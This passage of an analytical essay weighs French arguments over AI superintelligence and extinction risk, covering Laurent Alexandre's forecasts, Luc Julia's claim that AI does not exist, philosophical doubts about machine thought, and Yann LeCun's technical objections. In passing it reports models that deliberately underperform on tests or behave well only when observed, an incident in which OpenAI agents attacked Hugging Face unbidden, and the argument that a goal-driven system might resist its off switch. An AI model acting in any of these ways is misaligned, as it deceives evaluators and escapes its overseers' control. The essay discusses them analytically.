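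The IQ scores he gives to machines are harder to defend. He wrote that GPT-4 had a verbal IQ of 155 in April 2023 and that ChatGPT was gaining three points a month. An IQ score is a rank within a human population, and 155 puts a person ahead of about 99.99 percent of people. Roughly one person in eight billion should reach 195, so at three points a month ChatGPT would have passed everyone alive by the summer of 2024. Scores much higher than that mean nothing, because there are no people to rank the machine against. Even within the human range, a machine's score doesn't imply the abilities that usually accompany the same score in a person, such as being able to see a long project through.

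### How the forecasts have done

Picard calls some of Alexandre's predictions "probably exaggerated", though he thinks they deserve reflection. Several have dates, including one in the 2017 book that orthodontists would disappear by 2030. An assistant would scan the patient's teeth, a system would design about fifteen clear aligners in a few minutes, and the dentist would only manage the relationship with the customer. The doctor would be reduced to something like a nurse's present role. These forecasts have more than three years to run, but they look unlikely to come true on time because patients, insurers and medical regulators would have to change their habits, and software would have to improve.

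In 2023, Alexandre expected GPT-5 or GPT-6 within eighteen months, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two years after he wrote, and began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He also expected a social crisis as soon as GPT-5 became widely available, which has not happened in the form he described. He repeated a prediction by the head of Nvidia that AI would be a million times more powerful than ChatGPT within ten years. That would require a doubling every six months, and the figure is no better a measure of intelligence than the charts of transistor counts.

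He was more accurate about the general direction of AI. In February 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital affairs minister, called ChatGPT an "approximate parrot". Alexandre replied that on the day of Hiroshima the same government would have called the atomic bomb a damp squib. The comparison is absurd, but Alexandre judged the technology better than Barrot did. In a later interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he points to researchers who said that AI would never solve high-level mathematics problems and who now find that it can surpass them. The record supports him on this. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score when that tier appeared in July 2025 was about 5 percent.

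His forecasts of what machines could do have therefore held up considerably better than his forecasts of how society would respond. In the interview, he also says that AI "should" surpass the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027, though a line quoted above it drops the "almost". A system could beat nearly everyone at mathematics and programming that year and still be worse than an ordinary office worker at some long, untidy task, in which case both he and his critics could claim to have been right.

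Alexandre's record also bears on the objection that he is not an expert. As a surgeon who sequences DNA, he has no special knowledge of machine learning, and Leroux and Larivée's complaint that the public defers to famous names could apply to him as easily as to Hawking. His best answer is probably that specialists underestimated what machines could do in mathematics. But the mistakes of some specialists do not make an outsider reliable, and readers do better to check each of his claims than to accept or reject them all because of who he is.

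### Does he now fear extinction?

Extinction was a minor theme of the 2017 book. Alexandre imagined an AI with self-awareness and free will, and reminded readers that *Homo sapiens* had eliminated the Neanderthals, who were also culturally advanced, a point he took from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The comparison makes the danger vivid, but it is weak evidence because Neanderthals did not design the species that replaced them and had no chance to test it or refuse to build it. It also doesn't address whether an artificial agent would seek power over people in the first place.

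In the 2023 essay, Alexandre predicts an "existential crisis", by which he means a crisis of identity, when AI challenges "what we are as individuals and human beings". English-speaking readers could easily mistake the phrase for a warning of extinction. He lists this crisis third, after a social crisis over jobs and an ethical one over brain enhancement. He also attacks apocalyptic talk about the climate, arguing that children who expect the end of the world will not be able to compete with AI, and promises the conquest of space and the retreat of death.

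His emphasis has changed by the time of the interview, which promotes a book he co-wrote on the 2027 presidential election. He says that AI could, rationally speaking, govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be "extremely dangerous" because it is an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He says AI should not improve itself without control or take decisions without human permission. These limits address recursive self-improvement and loss of control, so he has moved some way towards the concerns of AI safety researchers. He doesn't predict extinction in the interview, most of which is still about universities and the state. One of his headline demands is that the government dismiss every senior civil servant who does not understand AI.

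### The hearing of 7 April 2026

Alexandre presented his case to a National Assembly fact-finding mission in April 2026. The mission was studying AI in education and culture, so extinction was not on its agenda. Its report, *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), lists him in a round table with the philosopher Luc Ferry, a former education minister, and Olivier Babeau, Alexandre's co-author on a book whose title means "Stop Studying!".

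According to a summary of a clip that circulated on X, Alexandre told the deputies to "stop the denial". He said that models such as Claude already outperformed many people at programming, and he criticized the engineer Luc Julia, whom the mission had heard separately, for being too reassuring. His claim about programming was well supported. But Bengio and colleagues had found that agents still failed on longer tasks, so writing code better than many programmers did not yet mean that models could replace them.

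The deputies Chudeau and Calvez accept part of Alexandre's diagnosis but reject his conclusion. They cite a May 2025 inspectors' report in which 90 percent of teachers said they had not received adequate training in AI, which supports his complaint that schools are unprepared. They also quote the literary scholar Antoine Compagnon, who called teaching one of the few human activities that have not become more productive since antiquity, a remark Alexandre could have made. But they say teachers are undoubtedly useful, and they recommend letting pupils use generative AI in class from the first year of secondary school, two years earlier than the ministry allows.

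Alexandre says that AI's great weakness, its tendency to make things up, is disappearing, but they also report that its answers to questions about the news are still far from always reliable. He wants neuroscientists to run schools, but specialists at the Institut Robert-Debré told the mission that research on children's cognitive development had concentrated on disorders and neglected normal development. With that gap, neuroscience seems unlikely to be ready to take over education by 2040.

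### Did he put scientists off the subject?

One explanation for French skepticism is that Alexandre was so prominent that scientists came to associate all talk of superintelligence with transhumanist showmanship. This is plausible because he links the two himself. In the 2023 essay, he moves from OpenAI head Sam Altman's comments on the transition to superintelligence to Musk's implants and then to embryo selection. Mines Paris' *Revues scientifiques*, a reading list that includes research on genes and intelligence, also includes an article he wrote for L'Express in February 2018 under a headline urging readers to encourage gifted women to have more children. Such a headline invites the charge of eugenics, and a computer scientist might well have wanted nothing to do with a subject linked to it.

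But this explanation is an inference. Documenting it would require researchers saying that they had avoided or dismissed the subject because of Alexandre, and the best-known skeptics give other reasons. Ganascia's main targets are Kurzweil, Musk and Hawking, and his book on the singularity came out in the same year as Alexandre's *La Guerre des intelligences*, so Alexandre's success can hardly have prompted it. Besnier's criticism is older still, and LeCun mostly argues with the heads of American companies. Picard, the scientist who reviewed Alexandre's book, was not put off and recommended that people think about its predictions.

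The link between superintelligence and transhumanism also came from America, where Kurzweil promised both. Alexandre probably strengthened the link for French readers and politicians more than for researchers. Chudeau's foreword to the 2026 report contains a trace of it. He writes that some witnesses foretold a "transhumanist catastrophe" while others looked forward to an "augmented" humanity, and he congratulates the mission on avoiding both millenarian fear of technology and blissful love of it. Neither description fits someone who likes technology, has no interest in enhancing people, and worries that engineers cannot yet control what they are building.

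## Does it matter whether AI is "really" intelligent?

Luc Julia rejects the fear of superintelligence for a blunter reason than Ganascia's. He says that artificial intelligence does not exist, or at least not the kind people keep hearing about. Several philosophers have more careful reasons for doubting that machines think. But a machine's danger depends on what it can do, so such doubts are reassuring only if they also show there is something dangerous the machine can't do.

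### Julia's box of tools

Julia used the claim as the title of his book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, published in January 2019. According to *Luc Julia*, a profile on the French AI news site ActuIA, he was head of innovation at Samsung at the time, and the book was a reply to falsehoods about AI.

ChatGPT did not change Luc Julia's view that artificial intelligence does not exist. Zonebourse's *Pour Luc Julia, "l'intelligence artificielle n'existe toujours pas"* (February 2026) reported that he would rather read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", because the tool adds to its user's intelligence. He also thinks people should speak of AIs in the plural, since each system is good at one thing, "a bit like a hammer or a screwdriver". The article cites the Pascaline, a mechanical calculator from 1642 that added faster and more reliably than a person, and IBM's Deep Blue, which beat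 the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Julia says machines have always been able to beat the human brain, provided they specialised. He calls the idea of an AI that surpasses people in every field "completely ridiculous".

The reason, as Zonebourse reports it, is that general-purpose models learn from the whole internet, and much of the internet is unreliable, unethical or badly written. This sounds like common sense, but a system can be more accurate than any of its sources. Suppose three websites each answer yes-or-no medical questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. A reader who always goes with the majority is right when all three sites are right or when exactly two are:

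0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

That is about 78 percent, which is better than any of the three sites alone. The advantage disappears if the sites copy their mistakes from one another, as websites often do, so Julia has a point about subjects on which most people are wrong in the same way. His point is much weaker in programming and mathematics, where developers can run a model's code or check its proof and reward it for correct answers, however bad the text it first learned from.

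Julia prefers small models made for particular trades and cultures, which he expects to be more frugal and more reliable. His 2025 interview with the Luxembourg magazine Delano is headlined *There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI*, which sums up his opinion of large models. He doesn't object to language models as such. Infoshare's conference biography, *Luc Julia*, credits him with putting an LLM-based avatar into ordinary cars when he was chief scientific officer at Renault.

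He also thinks the large models cost too much. Every query uses expensive equipment and energy, and he accuses the companies of "dumping", or selling below cost to win customers. Critics who make the energy argument often compare AI with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The brain's efficiency does little to predict what employers will do, because they would compare the cost of a machine with a day's wages. A brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. A machine that needed a hundred times as much energy to do the same work would use 16 kilowatt-hours, which cost €3.20 at 20 cents each. Even if the chips cost ten times as much as the electricity, the total would be about €35.

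Julia's complaint about the companies' finances has a similar weakness, because a company can lose money on every query and still give good answers. He calls the excitement around AI a "permanent lie" and says, in substance, that firms such as OpenAI depend on new investment to survive. He may be right that investors will lose a great deal of money, and a crash would probably delay the most powerful systems.

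### How much of Siri did he create?

People who introduce Julia nearly always mention Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but their descriptions of his role in it vary a good deal. The Senate's *Convocation* (2025), the notice for his hearing before the economic affairs committee on 18 June 2025, called him Siri's "designer". The parliamentary channel Public Sénat called him its "inventor" in *IA : "la question de l'impact environnemental est fondamentale"*. ActuIA says "co-designer", and Zonebourse says only that people often present him as one of Siri's fathers.

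Julia played a real part in the history of Siri, but a smaller one than "inventor" suggests. In 2003 the Californian research institute SRI International won $22 million from a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, to develop a software assistant, in a project it called CALO. According to SRI International's *75 Years of Innovation*, the institute then spun off a company named Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, and the assistant appeared on the iPhone 4S the next year. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) traces the company's formation to late 2006, when two people at SRI looking for a commercial use for CALO brought in the project's chief architect, Adam Cheyer. MIT Technology Review's *TR10* (2009) lists Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber as the three co-founders, and does not include Julia.

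The best evidence in Julia's favour comes from Cheyer himself and concerns much earlier work. On the podcast Masters of Scale, Cheyer said that he built an assistant in 1993, before he had seen a web browser. Users said what they wanted, and the assistant passed the request to whichever computer offered the right service. The transcript lists his collaborators as "David, Martin, Luke, Julia", which almost certainly means David Martin and Luc Julia. Julia was probably still a student, since Champions Speakers, an agency that books him for talks, dates his doctorate to 1995. But the agency also says that he researched interfaces while studying, which fits Cheyer's account. SRI International traces Siri to research on software agents dating back to the 1990s.

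Julia also directed Siri at Apple, according to Infoshare, but publicity for speakers tends to flatter them. Infoshare says he was "involved in the creation of" the speech-recognition company Nuance, whereas another agency, Cyber Security Speakers, says he co-founded it. The fairest summary is probably that he worked on an ancestor of Siri, did not co-found the company that made it, and later ran the product for its new owner. Cheyer's testimony is evidence against calling him an impostor, but the parliamentary channel's term "inventor" is hard to justify.

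Julia's credentials matter to senators deciding whom to hear, but they do not settle whether he is right about language models, which work very differently from the assistant of 1993. That assistant may help explain his opinion, however. His description fits a program that sends each request to a specialised service, since such a program is more or less a box of tools.

### What a model learned from lists of chess moves

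Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known to YouTube viewers as Monsieur Phi, thinks the description doesn't fit language models. His book *La Parole aux machines* (2025) opens with the claim that "we have lost the monopoly on language". In *Robots parleurs*, a review of the book for La Vie des idées, Anselin (2026) notes that Giraud criticizes hasty talk about AI in the media. His particular targets include Julia's 2019 book and one by Raphaël Enthoven, the philosopher who debated Alexandre on television.

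Giraud answers the comparison between AI and tools partly by pointing to how each is made. In the older, symbolic approach to AI, engineers took a solution that humans had already worked out and wrote it down as rules. Anyone could match each step of the program to an instruction. With machine learning, engineers build a system that adjusts its own parameters as it processes more examples, and they can no longer read its calculations as the steps of a solution. They therefore don't know in advance what it will be able to do, whereas the maker of a hammer knows what the hammer is for.

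Some critics reply that there is little to discover inside such a system, because it is a "stochastic parrot" that repeats scraps of its training text according to their probability. Giraud answers with an experiment on a language model trained only on chess games in standard notation. Nobody gave it a board or the rules. Researchers found artificial neurons in the model whose activity depended on whether a particular piece stood on a particular square.

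To test whether this was a coincidence or affected the model's play, the researchers set those neurons to the values they would have if the piece were absent. The model then chose its next moves as if the piece were gone. The model had built a working picture of the board from lists of moves and was using it to choose the next one, though it still made some mistakes with the rules. Researchers at Anthropic have similarly changed certain internal values in the company's model Claude, which made it flatter the user or compulsively bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

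The chess experiment is good evidence against the parrot theory. It is weaker evidence about how well models represent the wider world, because a chessboard has only 64 squares and a complete set of rules. A model that can track chess pieces might have a very poor picture of hospitals or armies. The experiment also leaves open whether the model *understands* chess, and the philosophers' objections start with that question.

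### Better reasons for doubting that machines think

The most famous objection is the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to produce sensible answers, which he passes back. They conclude that someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle thinks that nobody does, and that a computer which produces fluent sentences understands them no better than the man does.

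Giraud replies to Searle that the man is only one part of the mechanism, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole room, including the book. This reply reflects Giraud's functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as a belief is defined by what causes it and what it causes in turn. On this theory, silicon organised in the right way could in principle have beliefs.

Philosophers have argued about this for decades, but deciding whether AI is dangerous does not require settling it. In his Chinese room story, Searle assumes that the room can answer as well as a Chinese speaker, so his argument cannot show that machines lack that ability. If someone passed in a question about how to break into a bank's computers, the answer would work equally well whether or not anything in the room had understood it.

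Anselin regrets that Giraud did not spend more time on critics who start from life instead of from language. The French philosopher Michel Bitbol holds that thinking is rooted in a living body. His approach highlights how easily words shift in meaning. For example, today's language models use a calculation called "attention" to weigh how much each word in a text matters for predicting the next one. Someone who takes the word in its ordinary sense may credit the program with concentration or interest. Canguilhem made much the same complaint about the term "artificial brain".

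Éloïse Boisseau, another philosopher, describes a "metonymic trap" in which people see an intelligent result and attribute the intelligence to the machine, when it really comes from what they do with the result. Nobody thinks a railway timetable knows when the train leaves, for example, because the traveller reads it and acts on it. The argument seems right for a paragraph that someone reads on a screen, but it applies less neatly to an AI agent that writes and runs a command, because the command affects another computer even if nobody interprets it.

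The online magazine Contrepoints published a popular version of the argument from life, titled *L'IA va-t-elle remplacer l'intelligence humaine ?* It defines intelligence as an embodied ability to solve problems on one's own, which helps a creature survive in an unpredictable world. On this view, real intelligence evolved because animals that choose badly die. A chatbot has nothing at stake because it can't die or feel hunger, and it has no desires, only goals that humans have programmed. The author readily admits to using a chatbot to research the article and draft parts of it, most of which the author then rewrote.

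If intelligence requires a body that can die, then no computer is intelligent by definition. Because this conclusion doesn't depend on how computers perform on tests, it gives no basis for predicting how well they will do. People who disagree about the definition can still agree on everything a computer will do next year.

### From "not intelligent" to "not dangerous"

Many people nonetheless take comfort from such arguments, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

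1. AI systems are not really intelligent.
2. Only something really intelligent could escape human control or overpower people.
3. So AI systems could not do either.

People usually leave out the second step, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention. But if *really intelligent* means having a body, feelings or a stake in the outcome, the second step is no longer obvious, because it is a claim about what things without bodies or feelings can do and needs its own evidence.

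By the definition in Contrepoints, Deep Blue was not intelligent, because it had no body that could starve and did not care whether it won. It still beat Kasparov, so he would have been wrong to think he could not lose to a machine that did not really understand chess. Julia himself thinks that specialised machines can beat people, so he cannot argue that only real intelligence can defeat a human. He has to explain why the abilities that would make a machine dangerous require real intelligence when winning at chess does not.

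A chess program is harmless because it can only choose moves in a game. A hypothetical program could use the same kind of search to choose commands to a computer network, with its score being the number of machines it controls. It would be no more intelligent than Deep Blue and would understand nothing about crime, but it could do a great deal of damage. It would be much harder to build than a chess program, because a network has no short list of possible actions and its defenders do unexpected things. That difficulty concerns the program's ability, and an engineer might overcome it without giving the program feelings or a body.

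Chess also helps answer the argument that a machine that wants nothing won't resist people. A chess program cannot fear death, yet it persistently defends its king because losing the king scores badly. It does not defend its power cable, because its model of the world doesn't include one. A system with a task to finish and a model of the world that included its own off switch might try to prevent people from using the switch, much as the chess program protects its king. This is the argument from instrumental convergence again. It may fail for other reasons, including Thorstad's, but not because machines don't feel hunger.

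Anselin makes a related point in criticizing Giraud. Giraud discusses models that deliberately do badly on tests, or that behave well only when they seem to be observed. He distinguishes three kinds of autonomy (choosing the means to a goal, choosing the goal, and changing one's principles) and finds some degree of each in language models. Anselin thinks this description is too human, especially as Giraud also says that such models simulate agents without being agents. He would rather say that a complex statistical system gives unpredictable results when conditions change than that a machine hides its aims. But he adds that the practical effects, including how dangerous the system is, can be similar under either description.

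Julia's comparison of AI to a hammer suggests a different reassurance, that the person holding the tool decides what happens. This is sound as a claim about responsibility, since a court should blame the company that releases a harmful system and not the software. It is weaker as a claim about control, because an AI agent, unlike a hammer, can act on its own. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people had set them to work, but nobody had decided on that attack. Even where people keep control, some of them will want to do harm, and a tool that augments its user's intelligence will augment theirs too.

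An AI system can also be dangerous because it is unintelligent. Contrepoints claims that most AI systems can recognize a cow in a field but fail when the cow is on a beach, whereas a small child would manage. The likely explanation is that nearly all the cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so the system learned to rely partly on the grass. This is a good reason to doubt that it knows what a cow is, and also a good reason not to let it drive a car or pick targets. The same kind of failure made the agent described earlier run to the place where its coin used to be.

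Doubts about whether AI is really intelligent matter to the argument about its danger only when they lead to a specific prediction of failure. One such prediction is that an image-recognition system will fail to recognize a cow on a beach, which anyone can test with a few photographs.

### Limits that machines have passed

Predictions that a machine will never be able to do some particular thing have a poor record. Giraud complains that when a machine does it, some of the people who made the prediction fall back on a vague difference between humans and machines that nobody can put into words. He compares this to a motte-and-bailey castle, whose defenders use the open courtyard in peacetime and retreat to the fortified mound when someone attacks. The vague claim is easier to defend than the original, more interesting one because it rules out almost nothing.

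Julia's title, "Artificial intelligence does not exist", is a somewhat similar case. The claim is startling, but many AI researchers would accept his explanation that he means "not the kind they keep going on about". Giraud is open to the same objection. Anselin points out that humans have lost their monopoly on language if speaking means producing coherent text in a conversation, but that this is much less clear if speaking also requires an intention, lived experience and a place in a society.

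There is also a practical reason for caution about the word *never*. A language model may fail at a task when someone asks in one way and succeed when someone asks in another. As Giraud argues, researchers recognize an ability once somebody finds a prompt that works, and because the number of possible prompts is practically infinite, it is very hard to prove that a model lacks the ability. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand works. A careful tester who tries a thousand prompts at random still has a good chance of finding none that do:

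0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The tester would miss the ability more than a third of the time. If a million users each tried one random prompt, about a thousand would find one that worked, and they could tell everyone else. A failed test sometimes does show a real inability, and testers can learn more by training the model on the task and seeing whether it improves. But showing that testers couldn't get the model to do a task is much weaker than showing that it can't do it, and the difference matters most when one success would be enough to cause harm.

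Mathematics is the clearest recent example of AI passing a supposed limit. In July 2025, models still failed nearly all of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and a sympathetic observer could reasonably have said that they imitated the look of a proof without being able to reason. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of the corrected set. The two sets differ slightly, but the corrections can hardly explain so large a change.

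This result tests Julia's claim, which he had repeated about seven months earlier, that machines beat the human brain only if they specialise. Deep Blue's victory fits the claim, because IBM built it to play chess and it could do nothing else. GPT-6 Astra is one of the large general models that Julia sees no point in building. It also writes prose and computer code, yet it did extremely well at a specialist's task.

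The result has limits too. Somebody else chooses a benchmark's problems, and they have definite answers, so the test is easy to mark and the skill is easier to train. A mathematician has to decide which problems are worth attempting, and may work on one for years without knowing whether a solution exists. The score is also weak evidence of ability in work where nobody can quickly check the answer, such as running a hospital or calming a frightened patient. Julia's worry about unreliable data is strongest in such cases.

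He could also reply, correctly, that he only called it ridiculous to expect a machine that surpasses people in *all* fields, and mathematics is one field. But that makes his claim easy to defend and not very reassuring. Carlsmith's argument only requires systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. Julia's claim would still be true if machines surpassed people in computer security, weapons research, persuasion and every other field except bringing up children.

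## Why does Yann LeCun think extinction is not a danger?

Yann LeCun expects someone to build a machine that surpasses people in every field, an idea Luc Julia calls ridiculous. LeCun therefore has to explain why such a machine would be safe. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, that engineers can give a machine fixed objectives and guardrails, and that they will make AI safe through repeated improvements, as they did with aircraft. He also argues that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, which would at least delay the danger.

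LeCun has other complaints about the warnings. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him as saying that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that he accuses Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models banned, though Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated such a ban. Both complaints could be fair even if the warnings were true, so LeCun still needs his technical arguments to show that extinction is not a danger.

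### Errors that multiply

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a short calculation. An LLM writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that each token has a probability e of sending the answer somewhere it can't recover from, independently of the others. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

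If e is 1 percent and the answer is 500 tokens long, which is about a page, the result is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

The model would write a correct page less than 1 percent of the time. Longer answers would be correct even less often, and the same decline eventually happens for any e above zero. LeCun concludes that the fault is in the design, so making the models bigger won't fix it.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the errors being independent and permanent. A model can notice a mistake and go back, as a person does when a sum comes out wrong. If it corrects 99 percent of its errors, only one token in 10,000 does lasting damage:

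0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of questions without a wrong token, but misunderstands the other 5 percent and gets a fifth of the tokens in those answers wrong. Its average error rate is still 1 percent per token (0.05 × 0.2), but 95 percent of its answers are correct.

Correction doesn't get rid of the problem entirely. If the answer is 100 times as long, at 50,000 tokens, the probability of success falls back to about 0.7 percent even with 99 percent of the errors corrected. The formula is therefore most useful for estimating how long a task a model can handle before its errors catch up with it. The chance of success falls to one half when

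n ≈ 0.69 / e

so halving the rate of lasting errors doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time.

### What METR measured

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something very close to this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on each task, then gave the same tasks to the models. METR's newsletter version, published under the same title (2025), partly supports LeCun, observing that AI agents often have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

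But METR's figures show the horizon growing roughly 270 times in three years, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If LeCun's formula describes these tasks, the rate of lasting errors must have fallen by a similar factor. Nothing in his formula implies that the rate will stop falling, so it can't show that LLMs have a ceiling.

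Growth has also sped up, from about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10 times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the version of the measurements that METR published in January 2026. The post's author expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

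These numbers have serious limits, and METR itself points out several of them. A 50 percent success rate is too low for most jobs. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026, and a correction in March had already cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks are also mostly software engineering, but people who share the graph often take it to mean that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

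In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares METR's graph with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that models manage much shorter stretches of it. He says the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the graph predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

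METR has since tried to fill this gap with a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes a warning that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

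The research institute Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. LeCun can fairly cite this as evidence that high scores exaggerate what LLMs can do. It is weaker evidence that LLMs will never do better, since nearly every earlier model would have failed the same test by a wider margin.

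### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's second argument against LLMs concerns what they learn from. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI* (2026), a Vietnamese article, sets out his figures. A typical large model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text at about 3 bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read it all. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

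16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

A four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun infers that text contains only a small, abstract part of what people know, and that more of it will not produce human-level intelligence. Children learn how objects fall, break and block one another by watching and handling them.

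The comparison measures learning in bytes, which are a poor unit for it. By this calculation, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing, while a physics textbook of a few megabytes condenses centuries of observation. Children blind from birth are a harder case for LeCun, because they miss all 115 terabytes and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. He could reply that they learn by touch, hearing and moving around, which is probably true, but that would mean the quantity of visual data isn't what matters.

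The argument also concerns whether a machine can learn the way a child does. A machine could lack a child's understanding of how objects fall and still be very good at breaking into computers, which doesn't require it.

### World models and JEPA

LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings, including what will happen if it takes a particular action. A person uses something like this when deciding whether they can carry a full cup upstairs without spilling it. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun explained at the RAISE conference in July 2026 why he had left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, says the company is building them for industry.

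The obvious way to build a world model is to train a system to predict the next frame of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next token, but predicting frames is much harder. An LLM can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A black-and-white image of just 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no system can list them all.

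A simpler system could make one guess for each pixel, but then it tends to blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a certain pixel will be white (1) if the ball goes left and black (0) if it goes right. A system that guesses the value p has an expected squared error of

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

which is smallest at p = ½. The best guess by this measure is grey, so the system predicts a ghostly half-ball on each side, which never happens.

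LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) avoids the problem by predicting a summary of hidden or future input instead of its pixels. An encoder turns what the machine can see now into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and an encoder does the same for the part that is hidden or still to come. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real summary. The system only has to predict the summary, so it can leave out whatever is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, and keep the position of the car in front of the tree.

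With this training method, the encoder could produce the same list for every image. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Engineers call this *collapse* and prevent it with extra training rules that force the encoder to produce different lists for different scenes.

LeCun presented this approach in a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that he described the big AI companies as stuck in a trench, all competing on LLM performance and unable to try anything else for fear of falling behind. This is a plausible explanation for why an entire industry might miss a better method. But the LLM companies' results are public, and no world model has yet matched them on the tasks those companies care about.

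### "A rather strange kind of superintelligence"

The hardest case so far for LeCun's claim about LLMs came two months after the lecture. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified the proof within a day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no human yet fully understood it.

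Two days after Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", in a post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces. He pointed out that no car has reached level 5 autonomy, the ability to drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, although companies have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

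Some people replied to LeCun that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training, which is a fair point and fits his own argument about what children learn by looking. Others said that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that its Fable 5.2 model controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks it never trained for. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most systems built specifically for robot control. Anthropic was advertising its own product, and unscrewing a bottle cap is far short of what an eight-year-old can do, but this is surprising progress for a type of model that LeCun considers a dead end in the physical world.

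The proof also bears on his argument about errors. It runs to about 17 million lines of code, and one false step could ruin it. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody caught, the chance of getting through all of them would be

0.999999¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 24 million. The proof could succeed anyway because Lean rejects an invalid step, after which the author, human or machine, can try again. With a reliable checker, errors cost time but don't accumulate.

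LeCun has partly conceded this. The Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October that current AI only reproduces knowledge humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions, because a computer can check much of the work in both fields, and software development is the skill AI companies need most to build better AI. It is also the skill that matters most for attacking computers, where an intruder knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

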